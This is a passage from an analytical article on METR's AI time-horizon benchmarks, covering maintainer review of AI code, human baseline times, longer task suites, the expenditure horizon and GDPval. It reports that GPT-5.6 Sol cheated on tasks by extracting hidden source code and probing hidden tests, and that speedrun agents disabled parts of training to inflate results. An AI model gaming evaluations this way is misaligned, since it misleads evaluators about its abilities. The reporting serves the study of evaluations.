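| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Apart from faults in the main function, solutions that passed the tests had most of these problems about as often as those that failed. The passing solutions were still useful. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix one, about a third of the time the maintainers had taken to do the whole job. METR suspected that such repairs helped explain why experienced open-source developers had worked more slowly with AI in its earlier randomised trial.

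Four passing solutions are too few to estimate an acceptance rate. If the true rate were one half, all four would still be rejected about 6% of the time. The reviewers were not maintainers of these projects, which have stricter standards than much other software. METR used a simple agent and thought that better tools or project-specific instructions might narrow the gap.

The second study was larger and used real maintainers. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that four maintainers had reviewed 296 AI-written changes, covering 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers worked on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's projects. The changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a change.

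The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore score 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

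The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes did not fix the issue or had bugs, some broke other parts of the program, and others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's standards. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes did not work properly. Claude Opus 4 had fewer outright failures and more changes whose only fault was poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved on code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

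The study was harder on the agents than real work because they had a single attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of passing review. The study was also more lenient than real work because METR asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, a fault that all four passing solutions had in the 2025 comparison.

METR also converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons.

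| Model | Horizon when tests decide | Horizon when maintainers decide |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of task lengths, so the individual horizon estimates are rough, and some are extrapolated beyond the lengths of its tasks. METR is confident only that horizons based on automatic scoring are much longer than those based on what maintainers would accept. It estimates that they are roughly seven times as long for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

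It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' scores rose more slowly than the test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores.

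Human grading has not always produced such a gap. Maintainers also graded models' work on the five issues from METR's own software, and the models did about as well as their horizons predicted. But those maintainers gave partial credit, awarding a quarter of a point to changes that needed minor corrections before they could accept them.

### When an agent exploits the scoring

A scoring program can also pass work that isn't a real solution. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on TH1.1 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. It also used code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information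 about a task's hidden tests.

The estimated horizon depended mostly on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest of the three estimates is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same model on the same suite. That is between four and five doublings, or more than a year of progress even at the 89-day doubling time METR found on this suite for models since 2024. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the usual rule puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos Preview. Counting the cheating as success would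 put it far above both.

None of the three treatments shows what the model could have done honestly. If the model took a shortcut on a task it could have solved properly, counting the attempt as a failure underestimates its ability. Counting it as a success rewards the model for getting around the test. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative, which is why that interval is so wide.

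METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. Instead, it used the long-term trend and OpenAI's scores for the model on other benchmarks to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing models. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Under its usual rule, different wording could therefore change a model's horizon without any change in its ability. This matters less for models that rarely cheat, but it makes comparisons unreliable when a model cheats often.

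### Can unrealistic tasks support forecasts?

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's results reveal almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He credits METR with listing the ways its tasks differ from real ones, but thinks it drew the wrong conclusion. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. These are the more realistic ones, so in his view there is a strong case for making that result the headline. (He considers METR's way of recruiting and paying its baseliners an even more serious problem.)

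The 30% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the messier tasks also tend to be longer, and some of the failures would have happened on tidy tasks of the same length. Witkin's doubts about the hours on the chart are still reasonable, because much real work is messier than anything in METR's suite, and the maintainers' study found a large gap even on small, well-specified code changes.

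However, a large gap alone would not make the chart useless for forecasting. If the measured horizon is too long by a constant factor, the real horizon still grows at the same rate and reaches each length a fixed time later. For example, if the measured horizon is seven times too long and doubles every 131 days, the real one lags by about 2.8 doublings, or about a year.

This reply fails if the gap itself keeps growing. If a measured horizon doubles every D days and the ratio between the measured and real horizons doubles every G days, the real horizon's doubling time, R, follows from

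1/R = 1/D − 1/G

If the measured horizon doubles every 131 days (D) and the gap between it and the real horizon doubles every year (G), the real horizon doubles every 204 days. After three years, the measured horizon would have grown about 330-fold and the real one only about 41-fold. A forecast that assumed a constant gap would overestimate the real horizon by a factor of eight.

METR's study of other fields found fast growth outside programming, and one reader commenting on Witkin's article at Transformer cited it as evidence that exponential growth is not limited to software. But that growth was on benchmarks with answers or outcomes that a program can check, so it is little guide to work that needs human judgement.

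Better evidence would come from having both programs and people grade the same runs, over several generations of models and on tasks that take from minutes to weeks. The human graders would need to judge human work too, without knowing who had done it, so that changes in their standards didn't look like changes in the models. If the ratio between the two horizons stayed about the same while the measured horizon doubled several times, the gap would be constant for that kind of work. The maintainers' study comes close to this design, but it covers little more than a year of models and few long tasks. Its ratios range from 2 to about 20 without a clear pattern, and its confidence interval for the difference in doubling times spans more than 13 years.

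The gap could widen, because training on tasks that a program can grade may improve models fastest on the kind of work that benchmarks contain. It might also close. In its 2025 comparison, METR saw agents make partial progress on documentation and tests, and it suggested that language models might learn to judge such work well enough to provide a training signal. More recent evidence suggests that the gap has not closed. According to Newsroom America, models still do worse on judgement than on coding in METR's November 2026 tests, and Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that results on real work inside AI companies are falling further behind the benchmark trend.

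## Whose working time the tasks are measured in

The maintainers who graded solutions to issues in METR's own software fixed such issues 5 to 18 times as fast as outside contractors. A two-hour time horizon can therefore describe quite different abilities, depending on whose working time it is measured in. METR's chart mostly uses the times of skilled people who were new to the project and finished the task.

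METR's formula uses only the ratio between the time a task takes a human and the agent's horizon. Halving all the human times would therefore halve every horizon, even if the agents performed the same.

### How a task gets its human time

The people METR timed on the HCAST tasks were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same software environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. For the one-step SWAA tasks, METR timed its own staff with a special web app, because its usual set-up added seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt.

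METR takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which can be well below an ordinary average. If three people take one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is about 2.5 hours and the ordinary average is about 3.7. Thomas Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicts models' success better. Kwa later estimated that ordinary averages would make the times about 25% longer.

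METR leaves out failed attempts when it measures how long tasks take people. On the HCAST tasks in TH1, about 460 attempts produced 286 usable successes. According to Kwa and colleagues, many people failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as lacking the right expertise, getting bored or being interrupted. The pay scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or give up, so they could move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

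A failed attempt can still provide evidence of how long a task takes, though. Suppose one person finishes a task in two hours and another gives up after five. METR would record two hours. Under survival analysis, a set of methods for data in which some people never reach the end, the second attempt would count as evidence that the task takes that person more than five hours, and the geometric mean would be at least 3.2 hours. Ignoring failures therefore makes tasks look shorter and lowers the horizons. Kwa and colleagues expect the effect to be largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

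METR paid the people it timed for at most eight hours per task. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* compares two imaginary tasks, one that takes people from 1 to 10 hours and one that takes them from 1 to 100. If everyone stops after eight hours, successful attempts at both tasks take between one and eight hours, so METR's method would give both tasks about the same human time. About 78% of people would finish the first task and about 7% the second, but METR's averages don't account for these completion rates.

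Kwa and colleagues also used their method to measure the baseliners' own horizon, counting failed attempts. It was only about 1.5 hours, which the researchers consider artificially low because of the pay scheme, so using people's success rates as the standard for models would be risky. A commenter on *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* says that Claude Opus 4.5's success rate now falls with task length about as slowly as the baseliners' does. If two curves fall at the same rate, they never cross, so a horizon defined as the length at which people overtake the model can become absurdly long, as with the title's figure, which is more than 800,000 years.

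If a task has no successful baseline, METR estimates its human time from the length of informal runs by people checking the task and from the times of similar tasks that baseliners have completed. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in TH1.1, compared with 6 of 14 in TH1. It also changed the human times of 26 existing tasks when it moved to TH1.1.

One HCAST contributor particularly distrusts the estimates for a task they wrote. METR estimates that the easy version takes 18 hours and the hard version takes 10, so an agent that could do only the easy version would get credit for the longer task.

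### Contractors and maintainers

METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers used issues from its own software. Both groups attempted four of them.

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 76 minutes |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 6 | 93 minutes |
| 9 (second part) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 64 minutes |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 | 88 minutes |

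The gap on issue 8 is probably too small, because the contractor's solution still needed changes before the maintainers could accept it.

The contractors were skilled but often didn't know the tools and techniques that the project used. Models usually did know them and struggled instead with the wider context of the code. Even so, contractors' times predicted the models' results much better than maintainers' times did. For example, Issue 11, which asked for simple comments in ten files, was the easiest for the maintainers, but the models never completed it in 30 runs. That result is much less surprising given the contractors' time of an hour and a half than the maintainers' time of five minutes.

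METR's time horizons are therefore best read as the time a low-context worker, such as a contractor or a new hire, would need. In the table, such workers typically take about 12 times as long as maintainers. If that ratio held for every task, an agent with a two-hour horizon would be doing work that takes a maintainer ten minutes.

The last column suggests a less extreme reading. The contractors took between 64 and 93 minutes longer on each of the four issues, as one would expect if learning the project takes a roughly fixed amount of time. If it takes 80 minutes, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer 40 minutes, and a task that takes a maintainer eight hours would take a contractor a little over nine. Four short issues aren't enough to show which reading is right, and a long project may also require knowledge that nobody picks up in 80 minutes.

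SWE-bench Verified offers a little more evidence. Its time estimates are for an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code. Kwa and colleagues had assigned about 4 minutes to issues rated at under 15 minutes, but their own baseliners took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four of them. Two issues rated at one to four hours took about 132 minutes on average, close to the assigned 120. The gap was again much larger on the short tasks, although the sample is tiny and the original estimates may simply have been too optimistic.

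Contractors are probably at less of a disadvantage on METR's main suite, because METR designed those tasks to require little background. But in 50 recordings that METR reviewed, baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to redirect network traffic between ports.

Kwa and colleagues think their baseliners were much more skilled than the average software engineer. If so, average engineers would take longer on the same tasks, and an agent's horizon would be longer if measured in their working time. The baseliners were slower than the best engineers at AI companies, though, so measuring in those engineers' time would shorten the horizon.

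### The first team to finish

Contest times can be even further from a typical professional's. The *Cybench* times that Peters used in his first cybersecurity study are those of the first team to solve each problem. A contest may have many teams, and the first to solve a problem is fast partly through skill and partly through luck.

Suppose 100 teams solve a problem, with a typical spread in their times of a factor of 2.3. If the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, the fastest team will be about eight times as fast as the median. An agent's horizon would then be about an eighth as long when measured in first-solve times as in median times. This bias would account for most of the tenfold gap between Peters's first results and METR's, though real contests vary in how many teams attempt and solve each problem.

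Contest times can also be too long, which lengthens the horizon. For example, a team's recorded time may include its work on earlier problems. But an hour of a team's time may represent several hours of individual work, and counting those individual hours would lengthen both the human time and the horizon.

### Three people per task

Witkin mainly objects that METR based its human times on a very small and unrepresentative group. The HCAST researchers recruited baseliners mostly through METR employees' professional network. Their 140 baseliners made 563 attempts, about four each. METR's first suite used 286 successful attempts on 97 HCAST tasks, about three per task, and Witkin suspects that the harder tasks had fewer. He argues that three people from the same social network are not enough to infer how long software engineers in general would take.

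He also objects to paying baseliners by the hour, at rates between $50 and $100, because they earned more if they worked slowly. But METR also offered bonuses for success and speed. A successful baseliner received half their hourly rate for each hour the task took people on average, and the fastest received another bonus at the full rate. For someone on $75 an hour, being the fastest on a task with a four-hour average was worth an extra $300, as much as working four more hours. It isn't clear whether the hourly pay or the bonuses had more influence on how fast baseliners worked.

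Kwa, writing a month after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, accepts that METR has few baselines for each task that has any. He considers METR's choices reasonable but says that some were judgement calls and that other conventions could change a time horizon by more than a factor of 1.25. He cares most that METR used the same conventions throughout. Kwa and colleagues had also varied the human times at random earlier, and the forecast trend hardly changed.

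The small number of people timed per task matters less than Witkin suggests. If individual times typically differ by a factor of 2.3, the geometric mean of three is still uncertain by a factor of about 1.6. But some tasks will come out too long and others too short, and much of this error cancels out when METR fits a curve to all of them. METR's recruitment is a bigger problem for the hours on the chart, because testing more people from the same network wouldn't correct it. If the people it recruited are all unusually fast, every horizon is too short. The doubling time would stay the same, though, as long as their speed advantage over other engineers was the same on short and long tasks.

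### Recalculating with uncertain human times

METR's confidence intervals treat each human time as exact. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an outside analysis, did the same because its author lacked some of the raw data. It noted that this made its intervals too narrow. ErnestScribbler's later re-analysis, posted on LessWrong on 29 November 2026, allowed for failed attempts, small numbers of attempts and tasks with only estimated times.

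Including the uncertainty in the human times made the confidence intervals for the horizons 14% wider. That is a small change for intervals that already span a factor of four or more for recent models, and it supports the view that random errors in the human times largely cancel.

Errors in the task times don't cancel out completely. When some hard tasks are given times that are too short and some easy ones are given times that are too long, success seems to fall more slowly as tasks get longer. According to METR, this tends to make 80% horizons too short and the strongest models' 50% horizons too long.

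Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, more than the 25% that Kwa gave for switching to ordinary averages. But METR has a good reason not to adopt the higher figures outright, because some of the failures had nothing to do with the tasks' difficulty.

The largest change, a 2.3-fold shift in either direction, came from a systematic error as big as the usual spread between people. If METR's baseliners were 2.3 times as fast as typical professionals, a five-hour horizon on the chart would be eleven and a half hours of a typical professional's time.

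Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so Witkin's objection is a good reason to distrust the exact hours but a much weaker reason to distrust the growth.

METR tried to match people to suitable tasks, so stronger baseliners may have worked on the harder ones. In that case, the times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, which would make the measured doubling time too long. Suppose the baseliners on five-minute tasks were typical and those on five-hour tasks were twice as fast as typical. Growth from a five-minute to a five-hour horizon would really be growth from five minutes to ten hours, or 6.9 doublings instead of 5.9. A measured doubling time of 131 days would fall to 112. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and asked METR for the data needed to do so.

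A bias in the human times might strongly affect a trend. On SWE-bench Verified, where the times for easy tasks seem too short, horizons grew about 60-fold from Claude 3 Opus to o1, compared with about sixfold on METR's suite. The tasks differ too, so the human times may not explain the whole difference.

Kwa argues that errors related to task length can't change METR's long-run doubling time much, because the suite's longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as its shortest. That range spans more than 13 doublings, so a twofold error in the length of the longest tasks changes the number of doublings by less than a tenth. He also passes on a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so METR could be misjudging how much growth sped up in 2025.

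If the error in the human times varies with task length, it distorts the doubling time more over short periods, because they contain fewer doublings. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart, the TH1.1 horizon rose from 1 hour to 5 hours 20 minutes, doubling about every 113 days. If the human times were right at one hour but half what they should be at five hours, the true doubling time would be about 80 days. If they were twice what they should be at five hours, it would be about 193 days, close to METR's long-run trend, and the apparent speedup would nearly disappear.

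## METR's second task suite and its tests of judgement

By mid-2026 the strongest models were too capable to be measured well by TH1.1, whose longest tasks take a person about 30 hours. On 20 November METR extended its chart with TH2, a set of more open-ended tasks that it estimates would take people far longer. It also tried out two kinds of work that no program can score.

Kinniment and colleagues present the new results as evidence about whether publicly available models can speed up AI research and development, which is a narrower subject than long tasks in general. They report a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days, which falls between the 89 days METR had found on TH1.1 for models since 2024 and the 131 days for models since 2023. At the new rate, a 16-hour horizon would grow to a working month in about a year.

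### What longer tasks change

Tasks close to an agent's horizon have the most influence on the estimate of that horizon, so adding very long tasks mainly affects the estimates for the strongest models. For an agent with a horizon of a day or more, a 64-hour task helps to show where its success rate drops, which METR could not see on TH1.1.

The new tasks barely change the estimates for weak models, which helps because METR cannot rerun every old model. When METR moved to TH1.1, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured earlier. Some of the others were no longer available, and the oldest would have needed substantial changes to the agent software. A long-run trend therefore has to combine results from different suites. This introduces little error as long as a given number of hours represents the same level of ability in each suite.

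Horizons on the new tasks may not be comparable with those on the old ones, because the tasks differ in more than length. In METR's first study, two extra points on its messiness scale cut a model's horizon roughly in half. If the new tasks were four points messier than the old ones and the penalty still held, horizons on them would be about a quarter as long as on equally tidy tasks. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would hide about seven months of progress. Rapid growth on the messier tasks would then be stronger evidence of an ability to do long tasks in general than the same growth on tidy ones, provided that the human completion times are accurate.

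Getting those times right is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and cost more than a million dollars. By comparison, GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost about a hundred thousand dollars to make, which shocked many academics in 2024.

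The million-dollar figure implies specialists who cost over $300 an hour. At the $50 to $100 an hour that METR offered its HCAST baseliners, before bonuses, the same hours would cost between $160,000 and $320,000. But 3,200 hours is probably too few, since it assumes that every attempt succeeds. On METR's long tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, so timing two successful attempts per task could require four attempts or more. For tasks of one working month, even two attempts each would take 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work for one person.

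The practical alternative is to estimate the times, as METR had already done for most of the longest tasks in TH1.1. As on TH1.1, errors in these estimates matter most for the recent trend. If the best horizon grew for a year at the reported rate, doubling every 3.6 months, but the estimated times for tasks near the final horizon were twice the true times, the true doubling time would be about 5.1 months.

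Estimators could instead infer how long a task takes people from how hard models find it, as *BRIDGE* does. For tasks of several weeks, this would partly assume the answer, because it relies on the relationship between human time and difficulty holding for tasks longer than any that people have been timed on. Fithian recommends plots for suites that gain longer tasks, and these could reveal a sudden change in that relationship where the two suites meet. They couldn't show whether the models had changed or the estimators had misjudged the hours.

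### A capability index alongside the hours

Kinniment and colleagues also model a separate capability index, the MCI. Such an index combines a model's results on many tests into one score. The score has no unit of time, so calculating it doesn't require knowing how long a month-long task really takes. The index also uses tests that give a clear result for a model even if its time horizon is beyond the range of METR's tasks.

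The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, shows how such a score relates to a time horizon. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam's critique of AI forecasts, a gain of about five ECI points has gone with a doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR has measured. If that continued, a model's horizon could be calculated from its score:

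h = h₀ × 2^((x − x₀)/5)

Here x is the new model's ECI score, and h₀ and x₀ are the horizon and score of a model that METR has already measured.

The further the new model is from the measured ones, the more the result depends on the assumption that each doubling of the horizon takes five points. At that rate, a model 20 points higher would have a horizon 16 times as long. If each doubling took seven points in that range, the horizon would be only about seven times as long. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used a similar index that Anthropic keeps for its own models to estimate that the best available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. His estimate is a reasonable extrapolation of METR's chart, but it isn't based on observing a model do a 40-hour task.

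An index is better suited to measuring whether progress has sped up, though even a reliable one doesn't establish the cause. In a heavily redacted study published in November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's internal index had risen 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. METR judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. In an analysis cited by Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much came from AI.

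An index is still limited by what its tests contain. If a program can check the answers to nearly all of them, a model that improves only at such work will appear to have improved in general.

### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

METR's tests of judgement address this gap. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, but it is much harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was a good one. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes the central question as how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks.

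In the first test, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is METR's own line of work, and its researchers scored the designs. Getting an evaluation to run is the easy part, and a program can check it. A useful design also has to measure something that matters, be hard to cheat on, and tell the people running it something they didn't already know.

METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but the designs have improved. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this work, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar."

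These two results look inconsistent, and the summary doesn't include an explanation. Perhaps the standard for a competent design is lower than what METR's staff would call useful. In that case, the lack of useful designs is weak evidence of how far the best ones fell short, and a modest further improvement could take models from almost no useful designs to a fair number.

The strength of the evidence from finding no useful designs also depends on how many designs there were, which Newsroom America doesn't report. If METR's staff had found none useful among ten independent designs, the true rate of useful designs could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. With fifty designs, the upper limit would be about 6%.

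A comparison with people's designs would also help, because most first ideas for an evaluation are probably not worth building, whoever has them. METR's study of code review used the approval rate for human-written changes to adjust for strict reviewers, but Newsroom America gives no comparable human rate for evaluation designs. The verdict is therefore good evidence that the models couldn't take over this part of METR's work, but it doesn't show how far they were from a typical researcher.

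In the second test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task isolates a skill that AI researchers need, because someone deciding between two research proposals has to judge which argument is better before there are any results.

Philosophical arguments have no answer key, so the models' scores have to be compared with people's, and people disagree. When two people's scores correlate at 0.5, even a perfect judge would correlate with either of them at only about 0.71, the square root of 0.5, assuming that their errors are independent. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is 0.95. The contractors and maintainers who graded code for METR had correlations close to these two values. A model should therefore be compared with how well people agree with one another, not with perfect agreement. Any remaining gap could reflect a lack of judgement or a difference in taste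 between the models and this group of people.

Neither test yields a time horizon. Moving from clearly below a bar to borderline above it is progress, but two verbal ratings a year apart are not enough to calculate a doubling time or predict when a model will be clearly above the bar. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that the models fell short on them.

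The new tests usefully extend METR's evidence to longer work and to work that a person has to grade, but they don't add much range across occupations. Their focus on AI research is sensible for studying whether AI will speed up its own development. As a sample of long work in general, it probably favours the models, because AI research is one of the fields in which AI companies have the most expertise, the most data and the strongest reason to improve their models. A trend in these tasks is therefore weak evidence of how soon an agent could run a building project or prepare a court case. The judgement tests also require only one product at a time, a design or a set of scores, whereas someone in charge of a project has to keep making such judgements and deal with the consequences of earlier ones.

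### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR tried another way around the problem of long tasks, by measuring them in money. Its metric, the expenditure horizon, is the budget at which an agent and a human produce the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the human is better value above it. According to The Decoder, METR based the idea on a pattern in its earlier tests, in which agents often did cheap, simple tasks faster than people but fell behind as budgets grew and the tasks became harder.

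The measure improves on a pass-or-fail score by giving credit for partial progress and by putting human labour, the cost of running the agent and the computing used for experiments into the same unit.

METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of performance as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time on standard hardware from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, through 82 recorded improvements. To estimate how much work this took, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. The contributors spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

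Six models then worked on the problem alone, each starting from the March 2026 record and spending up to $10,000 per run. The table shows the results for four of them and what the same gains would have cost in human work, at $2,500 per 1%.

| Model | Verified gain in speed | Cost of the same gain by people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | $0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | None | $0 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | About $2,500 |
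| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | About $3,750 |

The apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random variation between training runs. Across all the models, METR estimated expenditure horizons from $0 to $3,300.

The last column shows why the horizons are so short. If G(b) is the percentage gain an agent achieves with b dollars, its expenditure horizon is the budget at which

G(b) = b / 2,500

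An agent whose gains level off at 1.5% cannot have a horizon above $3,750, however cheaply it achieves them. To exceed that limit, it would need more good ideas. At METR's rate, people spending the full $10,000 would achieve about 4%.

The project's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, though many weren't very original. He called a low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5 the "coolest one" and described most of the others as parameter tweaking. The agents also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before it finished, which improved the measured result but would be useless in practice.

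The agents did much worse on the speedrun than on RE-Bench, where Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of its runs on four eight-hour problems. Both kinds of task involve improving an objective score, so automatic scoring can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that volunteers had already found the easier improvements to the speedrun, and each further improvement took people many failed attempts. Much real research is like this, and a suite of fresh problems with plenty of room for improvement wouldn't measure how well agents handle it.

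The dollar amounts are very uncertain, as METR stresses. They depend on two people's recollections, one model's estimates and an assumed wage. The limit on an agent's horizon rises in proportion to the human cost, so if a 1% gain really cost people $5,000, the limit for Claude Opus 4.8 would be $7,500.

The figures for human costs are also inconsistent. The volunteers made training about 33 times as fast, which takes roughly 350 successive gains of 1%. At $2,500 each, these would have cost nearly $900,000, but METR puts the total human effort at about $250,000. The early gains may have been much cheaper than the later ones, which could have cost more than $2,500 each. If so, agents that started from the March 2026 record should be compared with the cost of the later gains, and their horizons would be longer than METR estimated. Even then, the agents would have contributed very little to the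 project so far.

The top figure, $3,300, is the point at which an agent stops being the cheaper option on one problem. That sum buys 22 hours of work at $150 an hour, but this is not a 22-hour time horizon, because a time horizon depends on how often an agent reaches a fixed goal, almost regardless of cost. The dollar figure could rise just because an agent became cheaper, even if it couldn't do anything new.

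METR's test did not include the newer models Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which might do much better. Anthropic says that Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends and checks its own work more reliably, both of which would help in the speedrun. Opus 5 also scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models explore unfamiliar games without instructions, while Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%. This doesn't show that Opus 5 would find improvements that experienced volunteers had missed, but the twentyfold gain over Opus 4.8 is a good reason not to treat the $3,300 figure as current.

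METR's main reservation is that the agents worked alone, while researchers normally use AI as a tool. In theory, a person who knew when to hand work to an agent should get more from each budget than either could alone. METR doesn't assume this, because in some of its earlier work people with AI did worse than people without it. Testing it would require comparing the same researchers working with and without AI on problems like this one. METR thinks this experiment would be hard to organise but extremely informative.

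## Task sets drawn from paid work

METR wrote or chose the tasks in its suites, and nearly all of them had to be ones that a program could score. Other researchers take their tasks from work that people are paid to do.

METR's time horizons are a poor guide to success on these task sets, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's suite, but it completed only 4% of a set of freelance projects, half of which had taken people less than 11.5 hours. In the second quarter of 2024, the best models' horizons on METR's chart were only minutes, but workers in another study found about 60% of such models' answers to 90-minute tasks good enough to use.

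### GDPval: tasks by occupation

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, it includes the mainly digital occupations that earn the most in total wages, for a total of 44 occupations. GPT-4o classified the tasks listed for each occupation in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs, to determine which occupations were mainly digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work, for a total of 1,320. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client from a spreadsheet of prices.

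The median task takes an expert four hours, by the experts' own estimates. A few very long tasks raise the mean to between seven and nine hours, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses.

OpenAI shows graders a model's work and a human expert's, without labels, and asks which is better. The graders work in the same occupation as the expert. A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI has made public, Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score at launch, 47.6%. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, reports that the top score had reached 74% by February 2026, from GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI has since built an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra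 scored 6.2 percentage points above its predecessor on GDPval v2. This gain doesn't show how many of the longer projects the model does well.

On GDPval, models win most often on tasks of under two hours, and their win rates decline steadily as tasks get longer. This decline means something slightly different from the one on METR's suite, because GDPval compares the model's work with that of an expert who did the same task. If longer tasks are harder for experts too, their work also gets worse, and a model exactly as good as the experts would have the same win rate at every length. The decline therefore shows that models do worse relative to experts as tasks get longer.

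A win rate doesn't show whether the work was usable. When other experts reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they judged its work bad or catastrophic in 29% of ratings and better than the human expert's in 23%. In the remaining half or so, they found it acceptable but weaker than the expert's.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a model saves if an expert tries it once, checks the result and redoes the task whenever the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

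T = M + R + (1 − w)H

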